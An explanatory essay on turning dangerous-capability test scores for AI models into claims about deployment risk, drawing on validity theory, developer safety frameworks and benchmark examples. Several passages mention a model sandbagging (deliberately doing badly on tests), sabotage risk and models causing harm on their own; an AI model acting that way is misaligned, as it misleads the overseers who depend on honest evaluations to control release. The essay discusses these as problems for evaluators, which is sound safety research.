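# From Dangerous Capability Test Scores to Claims About Deployment Risk

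## What dangerous capability tests are and what is claimed from them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests on new models before release and, increasingly, during training. Government institutes and independent testing groups also run some. The results mostly reach the public through a system card, a long document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its known faults and the precautions around it.

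Only very large harms count as "severe". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for these risks, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers dangers on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Scams and hate speech matter too, but developers deal with them under other policies.

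Most of the testing covers three domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. The main worry about chemical and biological weapons is that a model could give a person with some scientific training the specialist knowledge they lack to make a dangerous agent. For cyberattacks, the main worry is that a model could find and exploit software flaws faster or more cheaply than skilled people can, whether an attacker directs it or it acts alone. The danger from automated AI research is less obvious because it is indirect. A model that could do the work of an AI company's research staff might speed up AI progress so much that models gain the other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Nuclear weapons get less attention. OpenAI lists them only as a research topic, partly because nobody can study their development fully without access to classified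 information.

The tests come in a handful of formats:

- In an automated question test, the model answers a fixed set of questions, on laboratory troubleshooting for instance, and a program or another model marks the answers.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model at length and judge how much its help would be worth to an attacker.
- In a controlled trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet; the difference in how well they do is the model's uplift.
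- A capture-the-flag task is a computer security exercise in which the model proves success by finding a hidden string of text.
- A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which the model can attempt a whole attack.
- An agent benchmark gives the model a computer and tools, and counts how many software or research tasks it finishes.

Almost all dangerous capability tests use proxy tasks, which are safe or simplified tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, without having anyone make one.

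Testers also try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, on its highest settings, with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). It still treats any single round as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

### Thresholds and safeguards

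A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or take other action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element of those policies.

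A safeguard is any measure that keeps an ability from turning into harm. Some safeguards target the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or adding classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. Others control who gets access, watch for misuse, or prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments used at an earlier stage to contain a model during research.

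Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's framework is at version 2, from April 2025, although the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" it. The table below shows their thresholds in the three domains. In the cyber row, a zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker.

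| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain them and use them. Novel weapons: it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back their development. | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Critical: it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, carries a threat through the full engineering cycle alone. |
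| Cyberattack | No separate threshold. | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: it finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" alone, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal. |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation. | High: the model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: it is a superhuman research agent, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running. |

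The third large developer, Google DeepMind, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defined them as levels at which, without mitigation, models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the newer version, gives essentially the same definition. To set a level, the company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to complete one. The levels cover weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). In April 2026 the company also introduced a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains.

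These thresholds are harder to measure than they look because several of them use a baseline from a past year. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and the value of a research assistant against its own researchers in 2024. Anthropic's test for novel weapons is whether the model would let a well-funded team do what, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baselines are set in the past so that a model can cross a threshold even if a competitor's product already offers the same help. But testers can't directly recreate the conditions of those years.

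Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold is the most elaborate case. It means a doubled rate of progress, or two years' worth in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the normal gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and a doubled rate would give 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other things slowed it down, leaving the overall pace flat. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

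### Three claims from one score

Developers use test scores to support three different claims. A rule-out claim is that the model lacks a dangerous capability or stays below a threshold. For example, OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that none of the three models it was releasing reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, its name for automated AI research. A rule-in claim is that the model has the capability or has crossed the threshold. OpenAI made several in November 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI said that both new models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that Astra, but not Sol, met the High threshold for self-improvement.

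The remaining claim is that the residual risk, meaning the danger left after accounting for safeguards, is acceptable. OpenAI also makes this claim in the GPT-5.6 card, where it wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

A developer that cannot make a rule-out claim has not thereby made a rule-in claim, and recently developers have often made neither. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the model as High, as a precaution. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Less than a month later, *Path to Astra* described OpenAI's preparations to release a model "with this level of cybersecurity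 capabilities". When a developer says it is treating a model as High, it is reporting a decision about what to do rather than a measurement.

Rule-out claims are getting harder to make. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the AI research threshold then in force, but added that being confident of this now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on that judgment alone.

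A capability score measures what the model can do with its refusals mostly out of the way, so claims about residual risk need other evidence. Whether an ordinary user could get that help from the released product depends on how well the safeguards hold up, which can be tested by, for example, paying skilled people to try to break them. OpenAI covers capabilities and safeguards in separate reports, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. Both go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, and then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Anthropic covers both in a Risk Report every three to six months, where it has to assess the risk left over from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The case for low residual risk depends almost entirely on safeguards after a rule-in claim, but far less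 after a convincing rule-out claim, because a model that cannot help with a weapon does little harm when someone tricks it into trying.

### What the law requires

Developers first made these claims voluntarily, but laws now require some of them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for regulation in the European Union, California and New York. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they have. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a risk framework and send EU officials a report on each such model, including a justification for judging the remaining risk acceptable. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies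 more on public disclosure. It requires model builders to disclose how they manage risk, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, and large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. In May 2026, OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how the company decides that a risk is acceptable and how it reports on models and incidents. None of the three jurisdictions sets a score that a model may not exceed. Developers choose the tests and set the thresholds, and the law requires them to disclose or defend their reasoning.

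### Effects in the world, percentages on tasks

The thresholds describe effects in the world, such as a novice creating a weapon, an attacker breaching a hardened system, or research moving twice as fast. A test gives only the percentage of tasks completed, so that reasoning still has to connect the score to those effects.

If a model scored 80% on an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting, that score alone would not show whether it had reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology. The threshold involves a novice, a real biological threat, and a comparison with what the same novice could have done with the tools of 2021. The test involves no novice, no laboratory and no comparison. The score would be alarming if written advice was all the novice lacked, but the novice might instead lack skill at the bench, which reading does not supply, and fail with or without the model.

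In the other domains, too, the test task differs from the outcome of concern. Solving capture-the-flag exercises on practice machines is not the same as breaking into "many hardened real-world critical systems", nor is finishing most of a set of research tasks the same as doubling the pace of a field.

Developers acknowledge this in their documents. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies that approximate" whether a model has crossed a threshold. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score at which it takes that possibility seriously, but it relies on "holistic judgment" to make the final finding. OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it can find evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Showing that a given test does so takes empirical evidence beyond the test's own scores. Anthropic went further in October 2024 and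 stopped tying its thresholds to tests named in advance, arguing that such tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Its current policy doesn't list the specific evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Outside readers also struggle to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, even when the developer makes clear which threshold each test bears on. The GPT-6.2 System Card (2026) groups OpenAI's biological tests under High or Critical. Mowshowitz reviewed the results and doubted that the models had reached Critical in biology, but added, "I am not so confident that they don't."

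Educational testing has long dealt with a version of this problem, since people also want to use exam marks to make predictions and then decisions. Its theory of validity divides the steps from mark to decision into four inferences (scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision), any of which can fail while the others hold. With the same theory, people who are uneasy about benchmarks can identify what must be true for a percentage to support a statement about harm, and check it for each kind of evidence.

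## Validity theory: the inferences between a score and a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, holds that only an interpretation or a use of test scores can be valid, even though people speak of valid tests. Marks in an algebra exam may be strong evidence that a student can do algebra, weaker evidence that the student will cope with calculus, and no evidence that a college should require everyone to study calculus. Some of these conclusions go much further beyond the exam than others.

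Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the professional literature explained how to collect many kinds of validity evidence but gave testers little help in choosing among them, which encouraged them to collect whatever was easiest. He compared them to a pilot who has lost the compass in a storm and reassures the passengers that there is a strong tailwind. Test theorists also gave far more attention to reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) than to validity, partly because reliability has rigorous mathematics behind it and needs no data beyond the test itself. AI testers face the same temptation. They can easily run an automated test another hundred times, but finding out whether it predicts anything about real attacks may take months.

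### Writing the argument down

Kane's remedy is to write out the reasoning before collecting the evidence. The interpretation/use argument, which Kane called the interpretive argument in 1990, sets out every inference and assumption that leads from the scores to a conclusion or decision. The validity argument then evaluates that reasoning, concentrating on the parts that look most doubtful. Newton (2013), in *Two Kinds of Argument?*, concluded that there is only one argument, the validity argument. Either way, a developer that publishes its assumptions before it has results can't quietly drop the ones that fail.

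Kane gives the example of a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college's stated reasoning is that calculus requires algebra, the test measures algebra, and the pass mark separates students who know enough of it from those who don't. But the college also assumes that the remedial course works, and that students who pass the test would gain little from taking it. If the remedial course teaches nothing, the placement system is useless however well the test measures algebra. Similarly, a capability threshold that triggers stronger safeguards reduces risk only if the safeguards work.

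For the parts of a single inference, validity theorists borrow the vocabulary of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *Toulmin’s Warrants* (2002) traces it to Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*, which replaced the traditional "premiss" and "conclusion" with a larger set of terms. In the placement example:

- The data are the facts at hand: a student scored 40 out of 100.
- The claim is what someone concludes from them: the student is not ready for calculus.
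- The warrant is the general rule that permits the step: students who score below 60 usually lack the algebra that calculus requires.
- The backing is the support for the warrant, such as the calculus grades of earlier students with similar scores.
- A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant does not apply: the student was ill on the day.

A qualifier such as "probably" indicates how firmly the claim follows. Warrants cause most of the trouble because people rarely state them. Kane similarly observed that a flawed argument from test scores usually contains a doubtful assumption rather than an error of logic, and that the worst assumptions are those nobody has noticed.

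### Four inferences about a surgeon

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) applied Kane's four inferences to simulators for training doctors and nurses. Suppose a medical board licenses surgeons partly on their scores in a virtual-reality simulator. A trainee removes ten virtual gallbladders, scores 85 out of 100 and passes.

The scoring inference is that the 85 correctly records what she did. If the software rewards speed but misses a nicked artery, the score is wrong before anyone interprets it. The board could check this by having experienced surgeons grade recordings of the same sessions.

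The generalization inference is that she would do about as well on any other set of cases the simulator could present. This inference is doubtful if all ten patients had ordinary anatomy, or if she did them all on one good afternoon. More cases would help, provided they are varied.

The next inference, extrapolation, is from performance in the simulator to performance in the operating theatre, where patients bleed and equipment fails. Cook and Hatala point out that hardly anyone cares about simulator performance for its own sake. The best evidence would compare trainees' simulator scores with ratings of their real operations. Boards might also cite a finding that experts outscore novices, but this is weaker evidence because experts differ from novices in many ways, and the scores might reflect any of them.

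The decision inference is that the board should license her. It can fail even when the earlier inferences hold, as Cook and Hatala show with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it produces many false positives, leads to unnecessary biopsies, and finds cancers whose treatment often doesn't help the patient. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats the evaluation of a use as a further task, which has to take the consequences of that use into account.

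### Fifty failures

A developer who tests an AI model relies on the same inferences. In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a small practice network with one planted security flaw. In each run, the model has to find the flaw, break in and report a hidden string of text. It fails all 50 runs, and the developer concludes that releasing the model adds no serious risk of cyberattack.

That conclusion requires at least four warrants. The table lists each one with its unstated assumption, the evidence that would support it, and the rebuttal a critic would probably try first.

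| Inference | Warrant | Hidden assumption | Evidence needed | Likeliest rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | If the model never reported the string, it never broke in. | The task was solvable and the tools worked. | A person solves the task in the same environment; testers read a sample of the transcripts. | A crashed tool, a short time limit or a refusal stopped the model. |
| Generalization | A model that fails these 50 runs would almost always fail on practice networks of this kind. | This network is typical of its kind. | Runs on many networks, chosen by a stated rule. | The planted flaw was unusually obscure. |
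| Extrapolation | A model that cannot break into practice networks alone cannot give serious help with a real attack. | Serious help requires the tested skill, and attackers will get no more out of the model than the testers did. | Experts look for other routes to the harm; testers use strong tools and a version that does not refuse; trials measure how much the model helps people. | A skilled attacker breaks in personally and uses the model for the rest of the work. |
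| Decision | If the model gives no serious help with an attack, releasing it adds no serious risk. | The tests cover every important cyber threat, and the results will still hold months after release. | Outside review of the list of threats; an estimate of what a wrong release and a wrong delay would each cost; retesting. | New tools appear after release and make the model more capable. |

The 50 runs help with only a small part of this. They are good evidence that the model would rarely succeed at this task under these conditions, because the number of runs limits how high its true success rate could plausibly be. But all 50 were attempts at the same task, so they are weak evidence about other networks and no evidence about an attacker who needs help only with writing convincing emails to a company's staff.

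Elicitation problems could go in more than one row. A refusal that the program records as a failure is a scoring problem. If the testers used poor prompts or gave the model too little time, the problem is mainly one of extrapolation, because the people of concern may do better.

The medical board wants evidence that the surgical trainee can do something, whereas the developer wants evidence that the model cannot. Educational testers have more experience with the first kind of claim, and they can usually assume that a candidate is trying to pass.

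### The assumptions do most of the work

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, brought argument-based validity to machine learning benchmarks and gave it a compact form:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. The measurement implies the inference only when combined with the assumptions. In the invented case, M(F) is "50 runs, no successes", I is "release adds no serious risk", and A is everything in the table's column of hidden assumptions.

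They recommend defining the intended inference exactly, specifying the conditions under which it would be valid, collecting evidence for and against those conditions, and limiting the inference to what the evidence supports before repeating the process. The developer in the example might end up with a narrower statement: "With the tools available this month, the model working alone is unlikely to break into small networks of this type."

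Their ImageNet case study shows why the fourth step is useful. ImageNet is a benchmark on which models sort photographs into a thousand categories, and computer scientists long treated its scores as a measure of progress in recognizing images. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject using an ImageNet score to infer a model's error rate on images in general, but still infer that a model that ranks higher on ImageNet will tend to rank higher elsewhere.

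Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Kane compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can close the bridge even if the others are sound. If a conclusion depends on every inference, the probability that they all hold cannot exceed the probability of the least certain one. Suppose a reviewer of the invented case gives scoring a 99% chance of being sound, generalization 95%, extrapolation 60% and the decision 90%. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four inferences hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 51%. Further testing of the same kind would raise this only to 53%, even if it made generalization certain. Work that raised extrapolation from 60% to 80% would bring it to 68%. The example supports Kane's advice to begin with the most doubtful assumption.

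A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. The model might be harmless even though the test was useless. A developer can also support one conclusion with separate arguments, so that if one fails the others still hold. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 served this purpose. But the arguments must not rely on the same assumptions. Two tests that assume an attacker will use the model without extra tools will both fail to support the conclusion if that assumption is false.

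### Why failures prove less than successes

If a model breaks into the practice network even once, that shows it can, once someone has checked that it didn't find the string by accident or remember the answer from its training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds on what the model can do. Failures do not give an upper bound, because a different prompt or a better tool might have produced a success.

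They illustrate this with a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A developer that had relied on the 5% result would have underestimated the model's ability.

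In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart examine both elicitation and the inference from performance on a proxy task to performance on the dangerous one. Failing the proxy rules out the danger only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route to the harm, a model could fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

Let P mean that the model can do the proxy task, and let D mean that it can do the dangerous task.

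- A rule-out claim needs "not P", which the failures establish only if elicitation was adequate. It then needs "if not P, then not D". This is equivalent to "if D, then P", so the proxy must be necessary for the harm.
- A rule-in claim needs P, which a success establishes. It then needs "if P, then D", so the proxy must be sufficient for the harm.

Even when a model breaks into a practice network, concluding that it could break into defended company systems requires extrapolation. A rule-in claim is still easier to support than a rule-out claim, because nobody has to show that the testers tried hard enough.

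Few proxy tasks are both necessary and sufficient. Easy tasks tend to be necessary, since a model that cannot read code, for example, cannot find unknown flaws in it. Hard and realistic tasks come closer to being sufficient, but a model can fail them and still be useful to an attacker. As models improve, they pass the easy tasks, and the developer loses its best evidence for a rule-out claim without gaining good evidence for a rule-in claim. This is probably partly why developers have treated some recent models as having crossed a threshold without claiming that they have.

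Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the capability is absent. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely a dangerous model is to fail the test. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, that a harmless model always fails, and that a dangerous one fails a quarter of the time, either because elicitation is weak or because it could cause the harm by a route the test doesn't measure. After a failure, the chance of danger is (0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90), or about 2.7%, so the failure is some evidence that the model is harmless. Repeating the test will never bring the figure much lower, because a dangerous model that fails for one of these reasons will keep failing. Only better elicitation or a better proxy can reduce the chance that a dangerous model fails, and in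 practice nobody knows whether that chance is a quarter or three quarters.

Social scientists met a similar difficulty in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Freiesleben and Zezulka use as their other case study. Teams submitted 160 models that used years of survey data to predict how 15-year-olds from mostly poor American families were doing. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The data covered 4,242 families, which is very few for 12,942 recorded features. Later interviews also found influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong support network outside the immediate family. The poor results therefore supported a claim about prediction with the data usually available, but did not show that such outcomes cannot be predicted.

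The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a rule-out claim is possible in principle, because testers need only get more out of the model than attackers could. Testers can have advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that testers were using these advantages well enough.

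The standard is much higher for a model that might cause harm on its own, because testers would have to come close to the limit of what the model can do by any method, including methods that no person would think of. The model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on the test. Extra training on examples of correct answers can bring out hidden abilities, but there are no examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

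### Inability safety cases

Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. An inability safety case is an argument that an AI model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause serious harm. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability safety case about cyberattacks.

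The template starts at the end of Kane's chain, with the main claim that the model does not have capabilities that pose unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. This involves identifying risk models, which are accounts of how an attack could lead to harm, deriving proxy tasks from them, and defining the settings in which to test the model on those tasks. The test results are at the bottom of this structure.

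This is the same reasoning as in the 50-run example, in different notation. The results are Toulmin's data, and the justification for each proxy task and test setting is backing for a warrant. Working downward from the harm helps in practice because the developer has to describe the routes to harm before choosing a test, whereas someone who starts with a convenient benchmark may never ask what it leaves out.

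But the format cannot supply missing evidence. An inability case still needs necessary proxies and adequate elicitation. Unlike a single test, it also needs a list of risk models that includes every serious route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart think such a list may be achievable for misuse, with help from experts who understand attackers, but much harder for models acting alone. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with review by outside experts, and that development stop where the justifications are inadequate. This standard would be demanding, since Barnett and Thiergart say developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions well. Disclosure would be useful even to a regulator that rejected the halt, because outsiders need to see the assumptions to challenge them.

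### Audits of AI scores, inference by inference

Two papers from late 2026 used Kane's four inferences to structure the evaluation of their own AI scores. Both show what such an audit looks like, though neither is about dangerous capabilities.

*AgentStripes* (2026) proposes a maturity rating for AI agents, which a panel assigns from the files released with the agent. The paper has evidence for parts of the scoring and generalization inferences, but none yet for extrapolation or decision. It states hypotheses for future studies to test, for example that agents with higher scores fail less often when testers inject faults into their tools and networks. The extrapolation inference also has a version of the rule-out problem, because a low rating is supposed to mean that an agent's protective mechanisms are weak or missing, but it might mean only that the developer documented them badly.

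Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, went further and registered the audit's tests in advance. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one scale of model capability to measure how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. The scoring inference failed. Zhu could test nine of the benchmarks that linked older and newer models, and six of them behaved differently for models from different years. This would be expected if newer models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu could not establish generalization because too few models had taken the same benchmarks. The extrapolation inference passed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the scale and another capability index, but Zhu warns that "almost any competent capability measure" would pass such a check. The decision inference also passed, although the scale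 was most precise for the best models, where Zhu had expected it to be least precise.

Zhu then removed the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But the distances between the models changed enough that, under two of the three statistical methods, the estimated yearly fall in prices, measured in logarithms, shrank by more than half.

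This matters for capability thresholds because a threshold is an absolute level. A set of tests could rank every model correctly without showing which of them, if any, have crossed the threshold. A developer that has to say whether a model is safe to release therefore can't fall back on rankings, as researchers could when they used ImageNet to measure progress.

### Disputes about the framework

Some psychometricians reject Kane's starting point. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that validity is a property of the test itself. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an ability if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, regardless of what anyone can argue about the test. Their view has some appeal when the person making the argument has an interest in the result. Cook and Hatala compare the person who assembles a validity argument to an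 attorney before a jury, and a skilled attorney can persuade a jury of something false. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary, with the causal account describing what validity is and the argument-based one describing how people find out about it. That seems right for AI tests. Whether a model's cyber score reflects hacking skill or memorized answers depends on what caused the score, however good the argument, but a developer still needs a way to find out.

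Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, accepts that people validate inferences but wants to exclude decisions from the concept of validity. Cizek treats what a score means and whether anyone should use it as different questions, and argues that evidence on one cannot make up for a lack of evidence on the other. Proof that a biology exam covers the curriculum does not show that schools should withhold diplomas from those who fail it, and a change in the dropout rate would not show that the exam covers the curriculum. Shepard (2016), by contrast, argues in *Evaluating test validity* that interpretation and use belong together in one concept, which is also the position of the American professional standards for testing.

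Kane's and Cizek's positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Kane keeps interpretation and use in one chain but evaluates them separately, and Cizek agrees that a justified use requires a sound interpretation. Cizek's warning is still useful because the two are easy to confuse in a release decision. A convincing measurement of what a model can do does not show that releasing it is wise, and the success of an earlier release is little evidence of what the test measured. Cizek allows an exception where events after a test reveal that it measured the wrong thing. For example, in one experiment on how fast people could pack golf balls, the men did worse because the assembly line was too close for people with longer arms. Similarly, an attack using a model that had failed every cyber test would be evidence that the tests had measured the wrong thing.

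The decision inference also depends on the incentives a decision rule creates. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt Kane's condition that the rule should not harm the wider system, as an exam does when it narrows what schools teach. A rule that permits release whenever a model fails the tests does this kind of harm because it rewards developers for weak elicitation.

Another objection is that Kane's scheme is too easy to satisfy. If arguments only have to support the claims people make, a developer can always succeed by claiming less. For example, the claim "The model failed 50 runs of this task in October" is almost perfectly valid, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

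Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a test should not be thrown out merely because it cannot support the largest claim, since it may support a smaller one well. In their framework, the evidence required grows with the gap between what was measured and what someone claims. If a model can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but concluding that it reasons like a human expert is a much larger leap. *Measurement to Meaning* also notes that the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among its indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that the classification could become meaningless if the benchmarks do not capture the risk.

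A modest claim about test results becomes a problem when a decision depends on a larger one. Kane's scheme guards against this if reviewers apply it to how the results are used as well as how they are described, because the assumptions behind a decision are part of the argument even if nobody states them. A developer can describe its results narrowly, but when it releases the model it relies on a broad claim about what people will be able to do with it, and the evidence has to support that claim.

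## Automated tests: from recorded runs to a statement about ability

Automated tests provide the evidence about a model's abilities that is easiest to gather. A developer can put the same questions to every new model and compare the percentages, so system cards report many of them. Moving from a percentage to a statement about ability requires two of Kane's inferences. The answers have to be marked correctly (scoring), and the model has to do about as well on other questions of the same kind (generalization).

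Biology question sets are a good example to use throughout this section because safety claims have relied on them heavily and because models' scores on them rose from below expert level to far above it between 2024 and 2026. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, but they can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

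### Two question sets and their experts

LAB-Bench, released in July 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions about the practical side of biology research. They cover finding information in papers and databases, reading figures, working with DNA sequences, and spotting errors in lab protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. Human experts with internet access got about 79% of the protocol questions right, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

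The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers practical problems in virology labs, and some of its questions include images. The questions are multi-select, so the model must pick every correct statement from a list and no others. With five statements there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options.

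The expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is only 21.6%. Reaching that score takes real knowledge, although it would be worse than guessing on a four-option test. A VCT percentage therefore means little by itself, and people mostly use it to compare models with experts. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of the virologists who took the test.

### "Below expert level" as a safety argument

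As long as models did worse than experts, the gap could support a rule-out claim. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon lacks, among other things, an experienced adviser. If a model troubleshoots worse than an expert, it can't fully take the adviser's place, so the lack of an adviser remains an obstacle.

This argument was never very strong, since a novice might gain a lot from an adviser who is merely competent. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers arguments from inability good enough for systems with low capabilities, but says confidence in them should fall as results approach a threshold.

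Models quickly approached expert scores. Two months after LAB-Bench came out, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the protocol questions, just short of the experts' 79%, as Transformer reported. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat the product as High capability in biology. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61% on the VCT, nearly three times the expert baseline, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

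Once a model scores above the experts, its score can't support this rule-out argument. It doesn't establish a rule-in claim either, because written questions don't test hands-on lab skill, which controlled trials examine directly. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers on this problem, mostly about the gap between the measurements and an estimate of real-world risk.

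Question sets are still useful for spotting changes between models. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by about three percentage points on the VCT and did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialized knowledge. It concluded that there had been no distinct step change in biology. A developer can use a result like this to argue that a new model adds little to the risk from the old one, but any mistake in the assessment of the old model carries over to the new one.

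### Harder questions and simulated laboratories

When models saturate a test, researchers can write a harder one. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt LAB-Bench as *LABBench2*, which has more than 1,900 tasks. Most questions now require a written answer instead of multiple choice, and the model often has to find the relevant paper or file itself. In the protocol questions, an expert introduces an error that would ruin the experiment, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and the model has to find the error from a description of the failed result.

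Accuracy dropped by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model. Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap to the more realistic format, but many of the questions are also new, and some are deliberately more complex, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed. Their figure-reading questions come closer to separating the causes, because each figure appears in three versions: as an image, inside the full paper, and with nothing supplied, so that the model has to find the paper first. However much each change contributed, a model's old score of 80% or 90% reflected the easy format as much as its knowledge of biology.

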